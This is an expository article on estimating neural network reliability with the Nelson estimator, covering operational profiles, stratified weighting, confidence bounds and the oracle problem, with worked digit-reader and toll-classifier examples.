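# Estimating the reliability of a neural network from tests: the Nelson estimator and its use for classifiers

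## What the Nelson estimator computes and the model behind it

The Nelson estimator is a formula for judging how reliable a program is from the results of tests: take the share of the tests that failed and subtract it from one. Suppose that a team has a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and wants to know how often it will read them correctly in daily use. The team picks 200 images at random from the stream that the network receives, asks a person to label each one, and compares those labels with the network's answers. The network has 8 of them wrong. With F for the number of failed tests and T for the testing budget, which is the number of tests that the team ran and judged, the estimate is

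R = 1 − F/T = 1 − 8/200 = 0.96.

For a classifier, this estimate is the same number as test accuracy, but people use the two to make different claims. An accuracy of 96% describes the 200 images tested, while a reliability of 0.96 means that each new image has a 96% chance of being labelled correctly. Inferring reliability from accuracy requires a model of where the test images came from and where the new ones will come from. Eldred Nelson supplied such a model for ordinary software in the 1970s.

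Nelson worked at TRW, an American aerospace and defence contractor. Thayer, Lipow and Nelson published detailed data from large software projects in a technical report, *Software reliability study* (1976), and then wrote a book, *Software reliability* (1978). The book stays very close to the report, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Software Reliability* (2016), which describes both as quickly forgotten. Nelson also published the model in his own journal article, "Estimating Software Reliability From Test Data" (1978). Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, still cites the book for the formula when he tests a neural network.

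Most software reliability models of that period fit a curve to the times at which failures occurred during debugging, to predict how many faults remain or when the next failure will occur. Nelson's model does not use failure times and assumes that the program is not repaired between tests. His estimator is unrelated to the Nelson–Aalen estimator of survival analysis, which estimates a cumulative hazard from lifetimes and is named after a different Nelson, the statistician Wayne Nelson.

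### Demands, failures and the operational profile

Engineers usually define reliability over a period of time. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a report for the US Navy, defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. A classifier is idle most of the time, between requests, so it is more natural to measure its reliability per demand than per hour. A demand is one use of the system that can succeed or fail, such as reading one image.

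A failure is an output that does not meet the stated requirement. Guerriero counts every misclassification as a failure, which is the usual choice. A team could set a looser requirement, such as having the right answer among the network's top three, and would then get a different reliability estimate from the same tests. The failure probability is the chance that the network fails on the next demand drawn from real use, and reliability per demand is one minus this probability.

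The words "drawn from real use" matter in that definition because reliability depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in use. The same digit reader might serve a bank, where people write amounts slowly inside printed boxes, and a parcel depot, where they scrawl postcodes on wet cardboard. Its reliability would differ between the two places even though the network is the same. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter in a study of American defence systems, says of software in general that a single system will very likely have different reliability values under different profiles of use. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the profile it applies to.

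Finally, the estimator needs an oracle to decide whether each test passed, such as a human label, a rule or another model. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) link the oracle to the choice of what counts as one test, because a test run has to be a stretch of execution that can meaningfully be judged correct or incorrect. This choice is easy when the software classifies single images, but takes more thought when it tracks a pedestrian through a video, where a demand could be one frame, one second or one whole crossing.

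### Nelson's model

The model in Farr's survey starts with the set E of all inputs that the program can receive, numbered E_1 to E_N. A perfect program would answer input E_i with g(E_i), where g is the intended function. Because programmers make mistakes, the program they write computes a different function, g′. (Farr calls these functions F and F′, but here F is the number of failures.) On many inputs g′(E_i) is still within an acceptable tolerance of g(E_i), and the program fails only on the others.

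N is finite because a computer stores each input value in a limited number of bits, but it can be very large. The standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, for example, uses grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. This format allows about 10^1888 different inputs, nearly all of which look like static.

Both g and the tolerance need slight adaptation to fit a neural network. No one has written down g. For a digit reader it is something like "the digit that the writer meant", which is why the team in the example needed a person to supply the labels. It has no sensible value for an image of static, but that does no harm as long as the network never receives static in real use. The tolerance is simple when the output is a class label, since a label is either right or wrong. For a network that outputs a steering angle, someone has to decide how many degrees off is too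 many, and the reliability figure depends on that choice.

Now let y_i be 1 if the program fails on input E_i and 0 if it succeeds. If every input were equally likely, reliability would be one minus the number of failing inputs divided by N. Real use favours some inputs heavily over others, so Nelson gives each input a selection probability p_i, the chance that it is the one that arrives. The p_i add up to one, and together they are the operational profile. Reliability is then the total probability of the inputs that the program handles correctly:

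R = Σ p_i(1 − y_i).

A toy system with only four possible inputs shows what the weights do.

| Input | p_i | y_i | p_i(1 − y_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E_2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| E_3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| E_4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.96 |

The program fails on one of its four possible inputs, E_4, but its reliability is 0.96 because E_4 occurs in only 4% of runs. If it failed on E_1 instead, which occurs in half of all runs, its reliability would be 0.50.

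A count of known faults, or of known failing inputs, is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Littlewood and Strigini define the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on an input drawn from the operational profile, and they report field evidence that sizes differ enormously. In the systems that E. N. Adams studied in 1984, about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could fix many such faults and barely change reliability. The same caution applies to neural networks, because researchers can often produce wrong answers almost at will by altering images. We know from such images that some of the y_i are 1, but not the total probability of the failing inputs under the operational profile.

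### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

It can seem odd to attach a probability to a program, because software does not fail by chance as hardware does. A hardware part wears out at an unpredictable time, and two copies of it wear out at different times. Farr points out that software does not wear out, that copying it adds no new errors, and that duplicate programs give identical results. The National Research Council describes software failures as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same result every time. A trained classifier with fixed weights normally behaves this way too, giving the same image the same label each time, whether or not the label is correct.

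In Nelson's model, the program is deterministic. Each y_i is fixed at 0 or 1, whether or not anyone has checked it, and only the choice of the next input, i, is random. Farr explains that an error in code stays latent until some combination of inputs sends execution down the path containing it, and that there are so many possible combinations that ordinary use looks like random sampling from them. The same arithmetic applies to a neural network, although its failures come from demands that occasionally fall in regions of the input space where its answers are wrong, rather than from faulty lines of code on rare paths.

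This also explains how a reliability of 0.96 can be a fact about the system in its setting even though the network is either right or wrong on any particular image. The 0.96 is the probability that the network will classify the image in the next demand correctly, given that nobody yet knows which image it will be.

(Some systems do add chance of their own, for instance language models that sample their words. Then y_i becomes the probability of failing on E_i, anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula for R stays as it is.)

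### From the model to the estimate

The sum can't be computed directly because it has 10^1888 terms and the y_i aren't known in advance. Instead, it can be estimated by running the program on random inputs, with each input E_i drawn with probability p_i, its probability in real use. For each test, X is 1 if the program fails and 0 if it succeeds. The probability that X = 1 is the total probability of the failing inputs, Σ p_i y_i, which is 1 − R.

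When this is repeated T times with independent draws, the number of ones, F, follows the binomial distribution, as the number of heads in T coin tosses does. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013), an overview of models for evaluating software, describes Nelson's model as the Bernoulli binomial model plus some rules about the input data.

Below, R is the true reliability, which is unknown, and R̂ is the estimate 1 − F/T. Each test fails with probability 1 − R, so the expected value of F is T(1 − R) and the expected value of R̂ is R. This makes R̂ an unbiased estimator. If the team repeated the tests many times with fresh images, its estimates would vary around R. R̂ is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The probability of a particular sequence with F failures in T tests is (1 − R)^F × R^(T − F), which is largest when R = 1 − F/T.

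How widely the estimates scatter comes out of the same coin toss. A single X has a variance of R(1 − R). Variances of independent draws add, so F has a variance of TR(1 − R), and dividing F by T divides its variance by T². That leaves R(1 − R)/T. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

standard error = √(R(1 − R)/T).

R is unknown, so in practice one puts R̂ in its place. For 8 failures in 200 tests the result is √(0.96 × 0.04/200), or about 0.014.

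The formula does not contain N, so two hundred images are as informative about a system with 10^1888 possible inputs as about one with a million, provided that the draws follow the profile in both cases. T appears under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many tests. The standard error of 0.014 is small relative to the estimated reliability of 0.96, but it is about a third of the estimated failure probability of 0.04, which is usually the quantity of interest.

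Guerriero's experiment lets one check the formula against real repetitions. He trained LeNet-5, a small and old image network, on part of MNIST and treated 39,500 further images as the demands of operation, hiding their labels. With a budget of 20,000 tests, and with the hidden labels as a perfect oracle, he obtained reliabilities between 0.959 and 0.962 in ten runs. Their standard deviation is about 0.0009. The formula gives 0.0014 for 20,000 independent draws at a reliability of 0.96, which is somewhat too much. But 20,000 is half of the whole pool, and if he drew without replacement, two runs would share a good many of their images. The textbook correction for sampling from a finite pool multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 20,000/39,500), or 0.70, and brings it down to 0.0010. That agrees well with the scatter he found. (The correction is only right if the 39,500 images are the whole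 of what one wants to know about. If they are themselves a sample of a much longer stream of demands, the larger figure is the honest one.)

The formula breaks down at the high end of the reliability scale, where people would most like to use it. If all 200 tests pass, R̂ is 1 and the standard error computed from it is 0, which would mean that 200 images had proved the network perfect. The National Research Council, which calls the Nelson model "very simplistic", identifies this as the model's limitation. The problem comes from reporting R̂ alone, and adding confidence bounds resolves it.

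### Several demands in a row

A per-demand figure can make a system sound better than its users will find it. If demands are independent, the chance that k of them in a row all succeed is R multiplied by itself k times:

P(k successes in a row) = R^k.

At R = 0.96, the probability of handling ten demands without a failure is 0.96^10, or about 0.66. For a hundred demands, it is about 0.017. If errors on the digits are independent, the digit reader will get about one in three ten-digit account numbers wrong.

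Errors in the estimate grow in the same way. One standard error on either side of 0.96 gives an interval of roughly 0.946 to 0.974, which becomes 0.57 to 0.77 when raised to the tenth power. R̂^10 is also slightly biased, because an unbiased estimate of R does not remain unbiased when raised to a power. With 200 tests and a true reliability of 0.96, R̂^10 is too high by about 0.006 on average, which is small compared with the scatter.

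The same product leads back to the engineers' definition of reliability in terms of time. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* converts a sequence of runs into a failure rate by dividing −ln(R) by the time one run takes. If the digit reader handles one image per second, its failure rate is −ln(0.96), about 0.041 per second, and its chance of surviving t seconds is e^(−0.041t). For ten seconds, or ten images, that is again 0.66. The conversion is useful when the requirement for the surrounding machine is stated in failures per hour but the network's tests measure failures per image. It requires a rate of demand, because a system that gets twice the traffic will fail twice as often per hour with the same reliability per demand.

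### What the derivation needs

Four conditions went into the argument, most of them in a subordinate clause:

- the system stays fixed;
- the tests come from the operational profile;
- the tests are independent of each other;
- the oracle is correct.

In a fixed system, the y_i are the same in every test and in use. Retraining the network changes them, and so can a new confidence threshold or a different routine for resizing the images. After the causes of the 8 failures are fixed, a claim of reliability above 0.96 would need new tests, because the 200 tests were run on the old system. The fixes may well have improved the system, but the National Research Council notes that corrections to software sometimes introduce further defects.

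The probability of failure in a test equals 1 − R because the tests are drawn from the operational profile. Suppose that 90% of the digits in real use are clean and the network reads 98% of those correctly, while the other 10% are smudged and it reads only 78% of them. Its reliability is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.96. A tester who fills half of the test set with smudged digits, thinking they deserve more attention, will on average measure 0.88. That is a correct estimate for a user half of whose digits are smudged, but it is too low for real use. Farr mentions the same effect in conventional software, where testers often choose inputs to stress the program and so get pessimistic estimates. Testers who know the true share of each group can correct the estimate by weighting the groups' results accordingly. Overestimating reliability is more worrying, and a test set with too many clean images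 will cause it.

Some accounts, such as Söhnlein and Saglietti's *ERCIM News* article on testing software components, also require the failure probability to be roughly the same across the input space. The binomial argument does not need this. The network in the last example is far worse on smudged digits than on clean ones, but the argument uses only the overall failure probability, which combines the two. A mistaken profile hardly matters if failures are about equally likely on every kind of input, but that is not safe to assume of a classifier.

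Independence matters much more for the standard error than for the estimate. If each test on its own follows the operational profile, R̂ is unbiased even when the tests are dependent, but dependence can increase its variance. If the 200 digits had come from 20 envelopes with ten digits each, one writer's strange sevens could account for half of the failures, and the team would have learned less than from 200 independent draws. R^k also assumes independence, and clustered failures leave longer failure-free stretches between them. Nelson knew that testers often do not choose runs independently, and he extended the model to allow for it.

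The derivation assumed that the oracle was correct, so that the recorded result of each test was the true y_i. Littlewood and Strigini warn that real oracles are usually imperfect in both directions. They flag some correct behaviour as failure and miss some real failures. The estimate is more sensitive to these errors when reliability is high, because there are few true failures. In the digit example, if 2% of the labels were wrong, all four of them on images that the network had read correctly, F would rise from 8 to 12. The estimate would fall to 0.94, and the apparent failure probability would increase by half.

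Anyone who reports test accuracy has already done the arithmetic in Nelson's formula. The older tradition adds a list of conditions for judging what that accuracy is evidence for. Guerriero warns that the error rate measured at the end of training may be a poor predictor of the error rate in operation if the operational data look very different from the training data. The usual test set is a random part of the collection that also supplied the training data. Its p_i therefore depend on the choices of the people who assembled that collection, such as which writers they asked, which scanner they used and which illegible samples they threw away. Accuracy on that test set is a good Nelson estimate for a user whose demands are gathered and filtered in the same way.

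## Stating the claim and drawing tests from real use

A reliability figure applies to one particular use of a system, so a team has to decide which use it means before it gathers any tests. Suppose that a network looks at vehicles as they approach a toll station and sorts them into cars, vans and lorries, so that the barrier can charge the right toll. The team responsible for it might write down this claim:

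> Version 3.2 of the classifier, with its current cropping step and confidence threshold, charges the wrong toll or no toll to fewer than 3% of the vehicles that pass station A. We will accept this version if tests support the claim at 95% confidence. The claim expires after twelve months, or earlier if the software, the camera or the traffic changes materially.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes claims of this form for services built on language models. The example there is a chatbot for billing disputes, which its operator should accept only if, at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. (The 2.5% is hypothetical, as is the 3% here.)

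The claim covers the whole chain from the camera to the toll, but only at station A, because changing the system or the mix of traffic could change the reliability.

One demand is one vehicle, not one image, because the error rate per image does not determine the error rate per vehicle. If the camera takes five images of each vehicle and the network gets 2% of all images wrong, the errors could fall on 2% of the vehicles, with every image wrong, or on 10% of them, with one wrong image each. A system that takes a majority vote over the five images would mischarge 2% of vehicles in the first case and none in the second.

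The team also counts it as a failure when the network is too unsure to answer and the barrier charges nothing. It could reasonably decide otherwise, for instance if a clerk deals with those vehicles, but it has to decide. Zhao raises the same issue about chatbots that avoid a question instead of answering it wrongly, and recommends keeping failures of different severity apart. Charging a car as a lorry angers the driver and charging a lorry as a car loses some money, so the operator may want a separate claim and threshold for each error.

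The 3% should come from what the toll station can tolerate, such as how many complaints its staff can handle in a day. The 95% sets how strong the evidence must be, and a team can choose it independently of the 3%.

The team should settle all of this before it sees any results. Afterwards, it can nearly always find a definition under which the system passes, for example by leaving out unsure answers, counting frames instead of vehicles, or treating night images as a special case. A written claim also lets a second team repeat the assessment and get a comparable number.

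### Debug testing and operational testing

Most testing is debug testing, in which testers choose inputs they expect the network to get wrong, such as a van half hidden behind a lorry, so that developers can fix the causes. In operational testing, they draw inputs from the operational profile to estimate reliability. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, whereas an examiner wants to see something like ordinary driving.

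Debug testers who get a failure in 30% of their tests have done their job well, but the 30% is not an estimate of the failure rate at station A. The rate at the station is usually lower because real traffic is usually easier than the tests, but this isn't guaranteed, since the images that people find hard may not be the ones the network gets wrong. For example, a test set full of half-hidden vans could lack images of the glare on wet tarmac that causes most of the failures in use.

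Counting the faults that testers have found is no better. Adams studied nine large IBM products and found faults that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years on a single installation. Such faults come to light only because many customers run the same program. Across 5,000 installations, such a fault would cause about one failure a year.

Zhao calculates how much fixing faults lowers the failure rate. A fault that strikes once in 5,000 years adds 0.0002 failures per year, so removing 100 such faults lowers the rate by 0.02 per year. Removing a single fault that strikes every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. The calculation assumes that the rates of separate faults add up, and Zhao offers it only as an illustration. Similarly, 1,000 wrong answers that a researcher gets from the toll classifier by altering images may matter less than a single weakness, such as headlights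 at night.

Zhao argues that public benchmarks are often closer to debug testing because their makers choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses. A benchmark score can still support a reliability claim if someone can show how the benchmark's tasks relate to the intended use.

### Building an operational profile

According to Farr, Nelson suggested building a profile by dividing the range of each input variable into subranges and giving each subrange a probability based on its expected use. Farr gives the example of a program that takes a distance as its input. The tester might divide the distances at 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 nautical miles. If about a quarter of the distances in real use are expected to exceed 3,500 miles, that subrange gets a probability of one quarter, and about a quarter of the randomly chosen tests will fall in it.

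This works for a program with a handful of meaningful inputs. But an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and even two subranges per pixel, dark and light, would give about 10^236 combinations. The probabilities of single pixels are not much use either, because whether an image shows a seven depends on how its pixels combine. Someone also has to supply the probabilities, which Farr considers the biggest drawback of Nelson's models even for ordinary software.

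In 1993, the software engineer John Musa published a more practical method, which starts from what users do with a system instead of from the values of its inputs. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete, and an operational profile as the complete set of operations with their probabilities. In slides on the method, Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service where answered voice calls with no pager involved have a probability of 0.18, unanswered voice calls 0.17, and fax calls 0.15. A tester would then use 18% of the tests for the first type of call.

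For the toll classifier, Musa's list would have one operation, "classify a vehicle", with a probability of 1. The team could split it into cars, vans and lorries, but the list would still leave out darkness, rain and dirt on the lens, which may determine whether the network gets the answer right. A list of operations is a good profile when the program treats everything within one operation alike, but a neural network can give different labels to two images that look the same to a person.

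If a team's classifier is already in use, it is easier to log the inputs and draw tests from the log at random. The log is then the operational dataset. The team doesn't have to specify any p_i, because random draws from the log include inputs in the proportions in which they occur in use. This covers even combinations that no one thought of, such as a dirty lorry at dusk. The team needs to label only the images it draws as tests.

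A log also has gaps. One that runs from May to July contains no snow. If the camera software discards blurred images before saving them, the log will lack those images. Operators may also delete records for privacy. Before the first deployment there is no log, so the team has to borrow one from a similar station or simulate one, then adjust the proportions by judgement.

Tests can miss rare inputs even when the log contains them in the right proportion. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a fire engine, 1,000 randomly drawn tests have a 90% chance of including none. This hardly affects the reliability figure, because failing on every fire engine would raise the failure probability by only 0.0001. But if stopping a fire engine at the barrier is much worse than overcharging a van, the team needs a separate claim about fire engines and a separate set of tests for them.

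The most ambitious approach estimates the profile as a probability density over all possible inputs. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues do this with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each observed input and adds the bumps up. Their main example is a classifier of points in a square. They divide the square into 250 by 250 cells and multiply the density at the centre of each cell by the cell's area to get the probability that the next input lands there. To get the failure probability, they multiply each cell's probability by the share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong, then add up the results.

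In that example, the failure probability was 0.0030 when all cells were weighted equally and 0.0049 when they were weighted by the estimated profile. The network tended to make its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

Unlike a bare log, a density can supply weights for tests that came from somewhere else. But the method quickly becomes difficult as inputs grow, because the number of cells rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore first compressed each MNIST image to 8 numbers, and each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, to 16. Even then they could examine only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Where a cell contained no data, they had no true label for it, so they assigned one by a vote among the network's own predictions. This assumes that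 the network does better than guessing in cells where no one has checked it. Smoothing also does little for inputs unlike anything in the data. A kernel density fitted to a summer log gives some probability to inputs that fall between its summer images, but practically none to images of snow.

Both methods depend on data that reflect use, and the team's existing labelled training data often do not. Zhao and colleagues point out that people usually collect similar numbers of training examples from each category, because they want the network to do well on all of them. But if lorries make up a third of the training data and a twentieth of the traffic, a test set split off from the training data will have nearly seven times the proportion of lorries found in traffic.

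### Correcting the proportions

Suppose the toll team tests the network on 1,000 images from a summer log, 900 taken by day and 100 by night. It fails on 9 of the daytime images and 10 of the night ones. Pooling them gives R = 1 − 19/1,000 = 0.981, or a failure probability of 1.9%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 2.8%, so the version appears to meet its claim of less than 3%.

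But the claim covers a whole year, in which 60% of vehicles pass by day and 40% by night. The failure rate is 1% by day and 10% by night, so the rate for the year is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

| Stratum | Tests n_j | Failures f_j | f_j/n_j | Share of real use P_j | P_j f_j/n_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Night | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 19 | | 1.00 | 0.046 |

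The failure probability is 4.6%, so reliability is 1 − 0.046 = 0.954. This failure probability is more than twice the pooled figure, and the version misses its target by a wide margin. Only the weights have changed, not the test results.

Day and night are strata, which is to say groups that do not overlap and that together cover all inputs. The general form of the calculation is the weighted estimator

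R = 1 − Σ P_j f_j/n_j,

where P_j is the probability that a demand in real use falls into stratum j, n_j is the number of tests in that stratum and f_j is the number of those tests that failed. If the tests have the same proportions as real use, then P_j = n_j/T, the n_j cancel, and the formula turns back into 1 − F/T.

The correction has a price in precision. In each stratum the usual binomial variance applies, and the weights enter as squares:

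variance of R̂ = Σ P_j² r_j(1 − r_j)/n_j, with r_j = f_j/n_j.

For the toll classifier, the square root of this is 0.012. If the team had drawn its 1,000 tests in the right proportions from the start, 600 by day and 400 by night, the standard error would have been about 0.007. Nearly all of the variance comes from the night stratum, where 100 tests have to stand in for 40% of the traffic. (A team that knows the P_j in advance can choose the n_j to keep the variance small.)

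### Choosing the strata

Farr describes two versions of the weighted estimator from the 1970s that use the same formula but different strata. Brown and Lipow wanted to correct for testers who choose inputs to stress a program, so they divided the inputs into regions within which all inputs are about equally likely to fail. TRW grouped inputs by logic path, so each stratum contained inputs that make the program execute the same sequence of branches.

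Farr calls Brown and Lipow's regions impossible to determine. Knowing which inputs fail alike would require already knowing where the failures are. He adds that subjective guesses of the P_j introduce a lot of error.

Logic paths have the advantage that anyone with the source code can find them. There is also good reason to think they matter, because more use of a branch that the tests rarely reached will expose a fault in it. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) illustrates this with a toy program that has a common first part and two branches, each ten lines long. Testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but real use splits evenly, so the neglected branch runs 50 times as often as in testing. Bishop assumes that each fault sits in one part of the program, that every line is equally likely to be faulty, and that failures rise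 in proportion to how often the faulty part runs. Averaged over the three parts, the upper bound on the failure probability then rises by a factor of 17. If testing had been even and use lopsided, the bound would not have changed.

Neither kind of stratum carries over directly to a neural network. A typical image classifier applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so all images follow one logic path and fall in one stratum. Grouping images by which units inside the network switch on would put almost every image in its own stratum, because there are so many combinations. Measuring test progress by the code reached has the same difficulty. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on the number of random tests after which further tests stop reaching new code, and checks it on 7,198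 units of Java code and a simulated self-driving car. For the toll classifier, the first image already reaches practically all of the network's code, but this gives no evidence about how the network will classify the second image.

Homogeneous regions would be as useful for a network as for any program, but they are even harder to find. A change of a few pixels that no person would notice may change the label the network assigns, so misclassified inputs can lie right next to correctly classified ones.

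The weighted estimator is unbiased if the P_j are correct and the tests within each stratum follow the operational profile there, even if the strata are not homogeneous. Day and night are far from homogeneous, but the estimate of 0.954 is sound if the 100 night images are a fair sample of the year's night traffic. Teams can therefore define strata by whatever they record about each input, such as the hour, the weather, the camera or the label that the network gave. Strata that differ strongly in failure rate are still worth looking for, because a wrong mix of them distorts the estimate.

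### When the profile is uncertain

The 40% share of night traffic is an estimate, and the team may be sure only that the share lies between 30% and 50%. If P is the night share, the failure probability is 0.01 + 0.09P, which is 3.7% when P is 30% and 5.5% when P is 50%. Reliability therefore lies between 0.945 and 0.963. The cautious figure to report is 0.945, together with the range assumed for P. Zhao likewise suggests using a set of plausible profiles when no single profile can be defended.

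With more strata, the team can find the worst case by setting each P_j to its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the strata with the highest failure rates first, up to their upper limits. Suppose the team splits off dusk, and the failure rates are 1% by day, 4% at dusk and 10% by night. It believes that day has a share of 50% to 70%, dusk 5% to 15% and night 20% to 40%. The lower limits add up to 75%. Of the remaining 25 percentage points, 20 go to night, which brings it to its upper limit, and 5 go to dusk. The worst profile is 50% day, 10% dusk and 40% night, with a failure probability of 4.9%.

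It can be more useful to ask which profile would make the claim false. If the profile has only day and night, and P is the night share of traffic, the failure rate 0.01 + 0.09P reaches 3% at P = 0.22. If the team knows that more than 22% of the year's traffic comes at night, it can tell that a version tested in summer will miss its target over the year, even without knowing the exact share.

Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, put errors into the profiles of simulated programs and found that the error in estimated reliability grew nonlinearly with the errors in the profile. They studied four models that predict reliability from the history of failures during debugging, so their result does not apply directly to the Nelson estimator. The weighted estimate is linear in the P_j, and each percentage point of error in the share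 of night traffic shifts R by 0.0009. However, the probability of handling a long run of demands without failure is nonlinear in R. If failures were independent, the chance of charging 100 vehicles in a row correctly would be 0.15 with the pooled R of 0.981, but 0.009 with the corrected 0.954.

The size of the shift depends on how much the strata differ. Zhao cites results for the language model GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Its overall score could be anywhere between the two, depending on the assumed mix of tasks.

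Recomputing R over a range of profiles has one blind spot. If no test failed in any stratum, every f_j is zero and R̂ is 1 whatever the P_j are, which suggests that the profile is irrelevant. In fact it can matter a great deal, because some strata may have had hardly any tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, deal with this case for reactor protection systems, which must pass thousands of simulated emergencies without a failure. Instead of R̂ they look at the upper confidence bound on the failure probability. A simple and slightly pessimistic formula for it is

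bound = ln(1/α) × the largest value of P_j/n_j,

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. When the tests match real use, every P_j/n_j equals 1/T, and 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of about 0.001.

In their example, one of five classes of demand had only 6 of the 3,000 tests. If this class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the exact bound rises to 0.040, which is 40 times the original (the simple formula gives 0.051). It rises this much because six passes are very weak evidence. A system that fails on 39% of the demands in a class still has a 5% chance of passing six tests in a row, and failures at that rate in this class would affect about 4% of all demands. The tests no longer support the old claim, although nothing has shown that the system is worse than before.

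Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy is to run extra tests beforehand in the classes that have few. If any class's share might be up to 10 percentage points higher than expected, adding 300 tests (10% of the original number) to the smallest class keeps the worst-case bound to a little over twice the original 0.001. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes keeps it at 0.001 whichever way the profile shifts, but requires 50% more tests. The toll team could have done the equivalent by labelling a few hundred more night images during its original labelling.

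Once the system is in use, its operators can count demands and correct the profile. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, propose this for self-driving cars that move to a new city. All cars report which class of driving situation they meet. The manufacturer adds these counts to the old ones and runs more tests if the estimated risk under the updated profile is too high. Pooling reports from many cars makes the profile adapt faster than reports from one car would, but it still adapts slowly when the old counts are large. If 10% of 100,000 demands in the first city were at night, and 40% of the first 10,000 in the second city are, the combined profile has a night share of only 12.7%, while a separate count for the second city would show the change at once.

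Counting also works only for changes in the mix of strata. Suppose that the toll operator moves the classifier to a station with no street lighting, where night traffic is still 40% but the network fails on 30% of it. The true reliability is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.874. The weighted estimate from the old tests remains 0.954, and no choice of P_j would bring it below 0.90, the old result for night images alone. Counting vehicles would not reveal the problem, because the shares of day and night traffic are unchanged. Comparing the images might show that the new ones are darker, but the team has to label some night images from the new station to measure how the darkness affects the failure rate.

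## Deciding which tests failed

The toll team can draw thousands of images from its log and run the network on them in minutes, but it still will not know F, because the log records the label the network gave each image but not whether that label was wrong. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In ordinary software, some failures are obvious because the program crashes or a request gets no reply. But a classifier that mistakes a van for a lorry returns "lorry" in the normal time and format. Guerriero cites researchers who call machine learning systems "non-testable" for this reason.

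### People, rules, votes and monitors

The usual oracle is a person who looks at each image. This is the most accurate method for tasks that people find easy, but it is slow. At ten seconds per image, checking 20,000 images takes 56 hours.

A rule can flag outputs that cannot be right. If a scale in the lane reads 30 tonnes and the network outputs "car", the network is wrong regardless of the image. Good rules raise few false alarms, but they miss errors that break no rule, such as the label "car" for a van that weighs as much as a car.

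Another option is to have several networks vote on the label for each image and count the majority's label as correct. This needs no outside knowledge, but someone has to build the extra networks, and the networks may share mistakes. Guerriero notes that errors in the training data are hard to find this way because they can affect all the networks alike.

Finally, a team can train a second model, called a monitor, to predict from the network's confidence or internal activity whether its answer is wrong. The monitor learns from labeled images, so it may do badly on images unlike those.

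(Testers also alter labelled images in ways that should not change the answer, and count a changed answer as a failure. That helps with debug testing, but it starts from inputs whose labels are known, so Guerriero rules it out for judging unlabelled data from use.)

### What automatic oracles did to one estimate

Guerriero's 2020 experiment with LeNet-5 shows how far an automatic oracle can shift the Nelson estimate. He estimated a reliability of about 0.96 using the hidden labels as the oracle, and also had two automatic oracles judge the same 20,000 tests.

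His own oracle combines three methods:

- Two hand-written rules use a division of the test images into digits below 5 and digits from 5 up. A label from the wrong group counts as a failure.
- A decision-tree algorithm extracts further rules from the training images, linking the brightness of certain pixels to a digit. He kept the rules with a confidence of at least 0.99.
- A random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by the probabilities that LeNet-5 gives to the ten digits. It learned from 2,500 images, of which only about 100 would be failures if LeNet-5 did as well on them as on the rest.

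He compared this oracle with a vote among LeNet-5 and two other networks. If all three disagreed, LeNet-5's label counted as correct. He ran each comparison five times.

| Oracle | R̂ with this oracle | R̂ with true labels | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and random forest | 0.920–0.926 | 0.960–0.962 | 3.8 points too low |
| Vote of three networks | 0.985–0.986 | 0.959–0.961 | 2.6 points too high |

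The standard error for 20,000 tests is about 0.14 points, so these errors are 27 and 18 times as large. Running a million tests would reduce the standard error to 0.02 points but would not reduce these errors.

About 800 of the 20,000 answers were failures. The rules and the forest flagged about 1,540, so at least 700 of their flags were false alarms. The vote flagged about 290, so it missed at least 500 failures. If the requirement had been a failure probability below 3%, the network would have failed it with its true figure of 4%, but a team that relied on the vote would have measured 1.4% and accepted the network.

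The vote is lenient because it flags an answer only when the other two networks agree on a different one. It misses a mistake if either of the other networks makes the same mistake, or if all three give different labels.

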